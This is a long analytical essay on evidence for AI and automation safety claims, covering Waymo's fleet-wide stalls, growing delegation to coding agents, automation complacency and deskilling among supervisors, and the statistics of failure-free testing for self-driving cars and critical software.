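But a shared fault makes cars fail together only when something triggers it in many of them at once. Only one car drove into the water on that occasion, though a storm that flooded many roads could have led dozens to do the same. The seven cars that entered roadworks on 18 May are a small example of cars failing together.

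A much larger one happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

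The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out, the cars sent so many requests that the workers fell behind, and cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it had per car.

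The cars failed together partly because they all depended on the same group of people. A test of one car at one dark intersection would probably have gone well, but it would have revealed nothing about the queue. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others and suggested that this is hard to fix if the company treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire.

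Injury-crash statistics don't include this kind of harm. If someone had died in the delayed ambulance, Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes would have been the same.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can quickly change how its whole fleet drives, which is impossible with a city's human drivers. Waymo restricted every car's driving near flood-prone roads on the same day as the flood incident. How much this helps depends on whether the fix works. More incidents followed the June freeway fix, and the same may have happened with school buses. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025 to stop its cars passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

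Human drivers also have common causes of failure, such as snowstorms and New Year's Eve. But people react to them differently, and one driver's mistake doesn't usually reveal a fault in all the others. A developer can recover some of that variety by releasing new software in stages. If a fleet runs *k* versions in equal numbers, and their faults are independent, the variance falls to 1/*k* of what it would be if every car failed together. Staged releases would help little in a power cut if all the versions still called the same remote workers for help.

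The replacement objection does little to weaken this part of the argument for stricter requirements. Even a fleet that prevents hundreds of injuries a year needs some assurance that its vehicles won't all stop at once, and its average crash rate can't provide that assurance.

### Delegation grows with experience

A company decides when to add cars or open freeways, so a regulator can anticipate those changes. A system's role can also grow because its users gradually let it do more without their approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this for AI agents, which can take actions such as running programs or sending messages.

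Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and from the interface other companies use to build Claude into their products. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could see only individual actions from the interface. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

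By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action, but the user can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. So as users gain experience, about twice as many sessions would run without approvals even if the amount of work stayed the same. The failure rate would then have to halve to keep the number of failures in those sessions constant.

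The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew too. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were probably also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work.

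This complicates the thesis that requirements should rise when greater capability leads to a larger role. Capability probably does lead to larger roles, but some of the growth here seems to have come from familiarity. A regulator that reviewed an agent only when its developer released a new model would miss that part of the growth.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence that experience changes people. It covers one company's products, used mostly by programmers, who can test an agent's work more easily than doctors or lawyers can. Users may also have been changing a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusual, so they may have been more eager to delegate from the start.

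Most of the actions were also low in risk. In a sample of 998,481 actions taken through other companies' products, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

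Exposure has meanwhile grown quickly. A later Anthropic report found that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the share of projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some of that work replaces work by programmers, who would have made mistakes too. Some of it is probably software that nobody would otherwise have written, so any mistakes in it add to the total instead of replacing human ones.

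More experienced users, who approved less, interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The study didn't measure how many serious mistakes people catch while watching, so it doesn't show whether the extra interruptions make up for the missing approvals.

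## How human backup weakens as automation improves

According to an old argument about automation, people catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves, because people who rarely see errors stop looking for them and get little practice at dealing with them.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate what they can and leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She argued that both jobs get harder as failures become rarer.

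After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Taking over from automation gets harder as operators' skills fade. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when something goes wrong and they have to take over. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

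Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of people supervising automated plants would never have run them by hand, as the first had. And if a computer had taken over because it made better decisions than people, she thought asking a person to judge those decisions was "an impossible task".

Researchers call the loss of attention "automation complacency" and the loss of skill "deskilling." A related problem, "automation bias," is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

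### Counting uncaught errors

If a system makes an error in a share *e* of cases, and its supervisor misses a share *m* of those errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error is

*u* = *e* × *m*

Suppose the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, while the share of errors that the supervisor misses rises from 5% to 60%. Uncaught errors then rise from 5 to 6 in 10,000, even though the system makes only a tenth as many errors. These figures are illustrative, as are all those in this table, which adds two more stages.

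| System's error rate | Share of errors the supervisor misses | Uncaught errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 in 250 | 25% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.95 |

The danger is greatest partway through the system's improvement. At an error rate of 1 in 250, the system is reliable enough for the supervisor to relax but still makes enough errors for the reduced attention to matter. At 1 in 10,000, the supervisor catches almost none of the errors, but very few occur.

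Inattention can make a supervisor who starts by missing 5% of errors at most 20 times worse, because nobody can miss more than 100%. If the automation's error rate falls more than 20-fold, fewer errors therefore go uncaught than at the start, even if the supervisor catches none. Uncaught errors may also never rise to a peak. If the miss rate rose from 5% to only 8%, 20% and then 40%, uncaught errors would fall at every stage.

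The miss rate can also rise without anyone becoming less attentive or less skilled. Suppose a system makes 100 errors. The supervisor catches all 90 of the obvious ones but misses 5 of the 10 subtle ones, so the miss rate is 5%. If an upgrade then removes the 90 obvious errors, the supervisor still misses 5 of the remaining 10, and the miss rate rises to 50%. The number of uncaught errors stays at 5 because the upgrade fixed only errors that the supervisor was already catching.

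### Evidence from experiments

Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work of gathering and analysing information, choosing an action and carrying it out. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

More automation was associated with better performance when the system worked (0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Of the nine experiments behind the second result, five found that more automation made takeovers worse, three found practically no effect, and one found the opposite.

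The trade-off looked sharper when systems went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. But only two of the six measured how well people took over, so the −0.90 is uncertain. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real workplaces.

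These experiments varied how much a system did, while the model above is about how often it fails. They support the idea that people become worse backups when they have less to do, but they don't show how fast the miss rate rises as errors become rarer.

Studies of clinicians show how high the miss rate can get. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, in which the very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. That gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. The same review reports that explaining the AI's advice doesn't reliably help and sometimes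 makes people trust wrong advice more.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The AI may still have prevented more errors than it caused, but a hospital shouldn't count on the clinician and the AI to make their mistakes independently.

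### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known study of deskilling by AI is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

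Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

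But AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer of them.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. The gap could be due to chance, but it makes a change in patients more plausible, because the same tool had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial and one would expect a higher figure here if the patients were alike. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have become worse at working without it. The number of advanced adenomas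 found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no lasting decline in polyp detection. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of patients in whom they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and after disappeared after adjustment for patients and other factors.

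Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills, but less so about their value as a backup, because a hospital needs the backup while the AI is in use. The Norwegian result also has limits. The AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it much, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

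The two studies make a short-term loss of skill plausible and a lasting one doubtful, at least over periods this short. Neither shows what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start, which was Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on certain highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, examined two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a human backup failed.

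On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact. Moments earlier, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda.

Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control doesn't slow down for stationary vehicles, so the driver is supposed to brake. Ford set this limit to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistake for cars. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system but didn't mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did nothing. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect such systems to respond with enough confidence in those conditions.

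A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. His longer glances, of 1 to 1.6 seconds, were at the central screen, where he was probably following directions to a charging station. The monitoring software still rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. It treated drivers as distracted only after they had looked away for more than five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the road only about 4% of the time and never get a warning.

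Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in BlueCruise mode was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. It hit a stopped car and pushed it into another. The drivers of those two cars died.

Alcohol played a part in both crashes. In Philadelphia, it had impaired the Ford's driver, and cannabis may have made this worse. She was also probably using her phone. NTSB blamed her impairment and distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise, and criticised Ford for a design that let the car go so fast. An impaired driver might well have crashed without any automation, so this case is weak evidence about how automation affects sober drivers. In San Antonio, the impaired driver was in the Honda, which may be why it had stopped there. NTSB attributed that crash to the Ford driver's distraction, which it again traced to overreliance, so this crash is the better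 example of complacency.

Two crashes can't show whether people drive more or less safely with BlueCruise than without it. Research on drivers' attention is also inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that only some earlier studies found that drivers look away from the road much more when partial automation is on.

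The San Antonio crash illustrates why danger might peak at partial automation. People who steer for themselves have to look at the road to stay in their lane. A driverless car shouldn't be allowed on the highway unless it can stop for a stationary vehicle. BlueCruise steers for drivers, which makes it easier for them to look away, but still relies on them to respond to a stationary vehicle when they are traveling at 75 mph. They may go thousands of miles without encountering one, and every uneventful mile gives them a reason to expect that the car will handle it.

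### Ways to keep people alert

If inattention is the problem, one solution is to monitor drivers better. In letters to NHTSA and Ford, NTSB (2026) asked for systems that add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. Such a system would probably have warned the San Antonio driver.

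A better distraction alert would do less for a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, much like an operator who writes down numbers without taking them in. Ford also didn't design its monitor to detect drowsiness or impairment, so a better alert would have addressed only part of the problem in Philadelphia. Monitoring is also another system that can fail, and in San Antonio it didn't recognise an inattentive driver. A developer who relies on monitoring to keep drivers attentive therefore needs evidence that it detects inattention.

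Training is the traditional remedy for fading skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. She noted that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little experience on the job. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* similarly proposes that professionals who use AI should regularly work without it, as pilots do without autopilot.

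Doctors at the Polish clinics still got frequent practice without AI after it arrived, because 47% of colonoscopies were done without it. Detection in those colonoscopies fell anyway. If the AI caused the fall, frequent practice didn't prevent it. Practice may protect skill better than it protects motivation, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

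Training has other limits. Instructors can't simulate unanticipated faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. An airline or hospital can require regular practice, but a carmaker probably couldn't require it of its customers.

Employers can also plant errors for people to find. Suppose a radiologist checks 100 reports a day from an AI that gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A real error then comes up about once every ten working days. If the hospital adds one planted error per 100 reports, the radiologist has one to find every day, and so has a reason to keep looking.

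Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to artificially raise a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A hospital might avoid this loss of trust by telling radiologists immediately which errors were planted, so that they don't blame the AI for them. The hospital would need to test whether that preserves the right amount of trust.

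Planted errors can also be used to measure the miss rate, which may be more valuable. If a hospital plants 200 errors and its radiologists catch 150, it has a direct estimate of the miss rate, 25%. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know about. The method also works only where someone can remove the error before it does harm, which rules out tests like parking a car across a highway to see whether drivers are alert.

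### Safety credit for a supervisor

A safety case may count on a supervisor to catch some of a system's errors, as car engineers do when they rate how easily a driver could avoid a crash. The uncaught-error model shows how this assumption can become outdated. Suppose the developer in the first example reduces the error rate to 1 in 1,000 but keeps the old miss rate of 5% in the safety case. The developer would then estimate 0.5 uncaught errors in 10,000, while the true figure would be 6. Both rates may have been accurate when measured, but multiplying them gives the wrong result because the miss rate dates from when errors were ten times as common.

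When a system improves, the developer should either stop taking credit for human supervision or prove again how many errors supervisors catch, using the new version, the people who will supervise it and their normal workload. Without the credit, the developer must assume that the supervisor catches nothing. If the target is at most 5 uncaught errors in 10,000, the system alone must then make no more than 5. Proving that the supervisor misses only 5% of errors would allow the system 100 errors in 10,000. Proving a miss rate of 60% would allow about 8, a gain that seems too small to justify the testing.

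The supervisor may still be worth keeping after the credit is withdrawn. Someone who misses 60% of errors in a system that makes 10 in 10,000 still stops 4 of them. But the supervisor's value also depends on how often they overrule the system when it is right, which the model leaves out. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that if the AI is better at the task, these overrides can do more harm than the supervisor prevents by catching errors.

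Miss rates should be measured again even when the system has no new version. Anthropic's users delegated more as they gained experience, so a miss rate measured in a supervisor's first month may be too optimistic by the end of the year. Paperwork won't show this change because, as Bauer points out, a regulator can see that a company has assigned and trained a supervisor, but not whether that person could still overrule the system when it mattered. The World Economic Forum's article proposes that rules require people to demonstrate this ability, which would at least produce a number for the safety case.

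Human supervision may deserve no credit as a safeguard against failures that unfold within seconds. Bainbridge held that a plant where such failures can occur needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

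## How much evidence a stronger safety claim needs

A safety case that doesn't rely on a human supervisor has to show that the system itself fails rarely enough. The simplest evidence is a test in which the system does its job many times without failing. Proving a failure rate ten times lower takes a test ten times as long.

### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who wants to claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p* needs a test that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

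(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, which gives the rule of thumb *n* = 3/*p*. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 uses without a failure, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence.

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, which covers dangerous behaviour by systems that aren't broken, uses the same formula for test driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard's worked example uses a confidence of only 67%. Raising that to 99% would make the test more than four times as long.

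"95% confidence" means that a system just short of the target would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the target. A developer who tested 20 systems that were just short of the target should expect one to pass by luck. A developer also can't rescue a failed test by extending it, because that gives a bad system another chance to pass. A plan that allows for one failure from the outset needs about 4.7/*p* uses instead of 3/*p*.

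*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applies the formula to US road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Showing that the cars are ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles, or 125 years for the same fleet.

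The human death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the 275 million miles is still roughly right. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, though their software changed many times during those miles. Showing parity on more common events would take far less driving. It would take 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, again if none occurred during the test.

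### How exposure sets the target

If society tolerates *K* severe events a year from a system that people use *N* times a year, the tolerable failure rate is *K*/*N* per use. The failure-free test must then run for 3*N*/*K* uses. If use grows a hundredfold and *K* stays the same, the tolerable rate falls a hundredfold and the test becomes a hundred times longer.

For example, if society tolerates one severe event a year, a system used a million times a year needs 3 million test uses without such an event, and a system used 100 million times a year needs 300 million. Both tests amount to three years of full service. If society tolerates the event only once a century, the test amounts to 300 years of full service, whatever the system's size, and no developer could finish it before launch.

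Aviation has long had targets of this kind. A common one for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that this target gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. At the same failure rate, a fleet of 100,000 would have about ten on average over that period. Bringing the chance back to 10% would require a rate a hundred times lower. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

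Holding *K* fixed is a value judgment. It makes more sense for failures human drivers don't have, such as a fault that stops a whole fleet at once, than for ordinary crashes, because robotaxis can reduce the overall number of crashes even as their own total rises.

### Better systems pass the same test more easily

This doesn't mean that a more capable system needs more evidence for the same claim. A system with a true failure rate *q* has a probability of about *e*^(−3*q*/*p*) of passing a test of 3/*p* uses. The table applies this formula to the two road-death tests.

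| True death rate compared with human drivers | Chance of passing the parity test (275 million miles) | Chance of passing the "ten times safer" test (2.75 billion miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | Almost zero |
| Half | 22% | Almost zero |
| One tenth | 74% | 5% |
| One hundredth | 97% | 74% |

A car that only matches human drivers will almost certainly fail the parity test, while one that is ten times safer will probably pass. The advantage of being much safer is even clearer in tests that allow some deaths. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this takes 215 billion miles of driving if the cars are really 5% safer, but 11 billion if they are 20% safer.

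The amount of evidence needed therefore grows because the safety claim gets stronger. A regulator who wants proof only of human parity has no statistical reason to demand a longer test from a better car. A longer test needs to be justified by a stricter safety target, which may follow from wider use or more dangerous work. One exception is a safety argument that relies on a system being unable to do something harmful, since greater capability can directly invalidate that argument.

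### The limits of testing

For very rare failures, even a modest test would take too long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software that must have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take on average more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would still provide very little information about the true rate.

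Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

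Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that at the 40th failure of a command and control system, engineers had tested it for 22 times the average time they then expected before the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

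Their best-known result is that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it only a 50:50 chance of running another *t* hours without failing. Justifying even odds that it will survive a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing without a failure.

Redundancy can reduce the testing that a safety claim needs, but the full reduction requires programs that fail independently. If two independent programs each fail once in 100,000 uses, and an accident happens only when both fail, the accident rate is one in 10 billion. Each program then needs only 300,000 uses without a failure. But in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer, which makes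 this another case of common-cause failure.

A more reliable solution is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the protection had to come from elsewhere. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system 100 times more reliable than the one at the existing Sizewell B plant, and they saw no matching progress in the ability to prove such reliability.

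### Adding evidence from before the test

A developer usually knows something about a system before the test begins. For example, engineers might have verified a car's simple emergency-stop system separately from the AI that drives it. Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such a detailed set of probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend and makes the most pessimistic assumption compatible with those beliefs about everything else.

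*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to RAND's example. Suppose assessors are 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and they want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the car is either exactly 100 times safer, with a death rate *g* of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, or slightly worse than human drivers, with a rate *p* of about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

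The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1. Miles without a death raise them, because a bad car would be less likely to have driven so far without one. After *n* such miles, the odds are 9 × *e*^((*p* − *g*)*n*). A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *g*) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessors had started with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the same calculation would have given 476 million. Prior evidence can therefore make the test much shorter, but weak prior evidence combined with pessimistic assumptions makes it longer.

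Most of the difficulty now lies in justifying 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than human drivers. That is a bold assumption, and assessors have to support it with evidence such as verification results or the records of similar systems. The method also can't support any claim stronger than the original engineering goal, no matter how far the car drives. When people die, it can require much more driving than RAND's method. In one example with 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles to support a claim that RAND's method supports after about 5 billion.

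### Updates weaken old evidence

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only for the version that was tested, and that every new version needs some road testing of its own. A repair can also fail, as Waymo's freeway fix did, or introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful, since most updates change only part of a system. How much of it still counts depends on how sure the assessors are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven the 69 million miles. The new version needs no further miles if the assessors are certain that it is no worse, but about 19 million more if they are 99% sure. Driving those miles would take RAND's hundred cars more than ten months, and the developer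 may well release another version before they finish.

If the assessors are only 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs about 170 million miles, more than the old version needed from scratch. The old version needed fewer because the assessors started out 90% confident that it was 100 times safer than people, and they have no such evidence for the new version. Fresh evidence about the new version would reduce the figure.

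Frequent updates may therefore make a system safer while making it harder to prove that it is safe. A developer can lessen this problem by keeping the parts that prevent accidents simple and separate, and by changing them rarely.

### When experts are no longer the answer key

A test also needs a way to decide whether each answer was right. This is easy for road deaths but much harder for chest X-rays, where the answer key is usually the opinion of radiologists.

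Suppose the radiologists who label the test films get 2% of them wrong, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. An AI that is wrong on 1% of films will disagree with the labels on about 3%, and one that is wrong on 0.1% will disagree on about 2.1%. The second AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is less than a third lower. An AI that copied every one of the radiologists' mistakes would get a perfect score while being wrong on 2% of films.

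Errors in the radiologists' labels become a bigger problem as the safety claim gets stronger. Showing that an AI misreads fewer than 1 in 10,000 films takes about 30,000 films without an error. Even an AI that read every film correctly would disagree with about 600 of the labels. Radiologists could look at those 600 films again, but if the AI is better than they are, they may repeat their original mistakes. Rechecking only the disagreements would also miss any film that the radiologists and the AI had misread in the same way.

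Using several experts helps up to a point. If three radiologists each get 2% of films wrong independently, the majority is wrong on about 0.12%. In practice, the majority is wrong more often than that, because a film that one radiologist misreads is more likely to be misread by the others, just as inputs that are hard for one programmer are hard for the rest.

Greater capability can itself make a safety claim harder to support. Even if the target stays at human parity, a system that far exceeds parity is difficult to grade with human labels, and people may be unable to recognise its rare remaining mistakes.

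### Smaller failures and simulated ones

If deaths are too rare to count, developers can count crashes, which are more common. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to an engineers' mailing list in reply to the RAND study. Seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from killing anyone, and about a million miles would be enough to show parity. Thomas (2016) answered that the cars would have to drive in the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often in each.

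Crashes also have to lead to deaths about as often as they do with human drivers. In RAND's figures, human drivers have 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for every 174 crashes. Suppose a self-driving car has half as many crashes but makes stranger mistakes, so that one crash in 50 kills someone. It would cause 1.9 deaths over the same distance, nearly twice the human rate. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but only data on serious crashes could rule it out.

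Near misses are more common still, and engineers can use extreme value analysis to estimate how often a near miss would have become a crash. Betschinske and colleagues think the validity of the results could range from poor to good. One worse substitute is how often a safety driver had to take over. Developers used to publish this figure, and it fell over the years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating the fall as proof of greater safety, partly because safety drivers may grow complacent as the car improves and fail to take over when they should.

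Simulation makes rare situations easier to test. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Engineers can also concentrate on the situations that matter. Suppose a car can cause a certain kind of crash only at a dark traffic light, and it encounters one every 10,000 miles. To show that this crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, engineers need to show that the car fails at fewer than 1 in 10,000 dark lights. If they know how often real lights go dark, they can do this with 30,000 simulated dark lights instead of 300 million miles of driving.

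But somebody has to think of dark traffic lights first, and the simulation has to include everything that matters about them, such as the queue for remote workers during San Francisco's power cut. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a simulator omits something that would cause a fatal crash. A cautious assessor then couldn't be more than 98% confident in the car, even after a trillion simulated miles. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing has shifted the doubt from the amount of testing to whether the test equipment and its answer key can be trusted. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing, including simulation, and found none that could replace it completely.

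### Waiting for the outcome

Later outcomes are a better standard than expert opinion for checking an AI's answers. If an AI calls a mammogram normal and the patient turns out to have had cancer at the time, the AI was wrong, even if a radiologist would also have called it normal.

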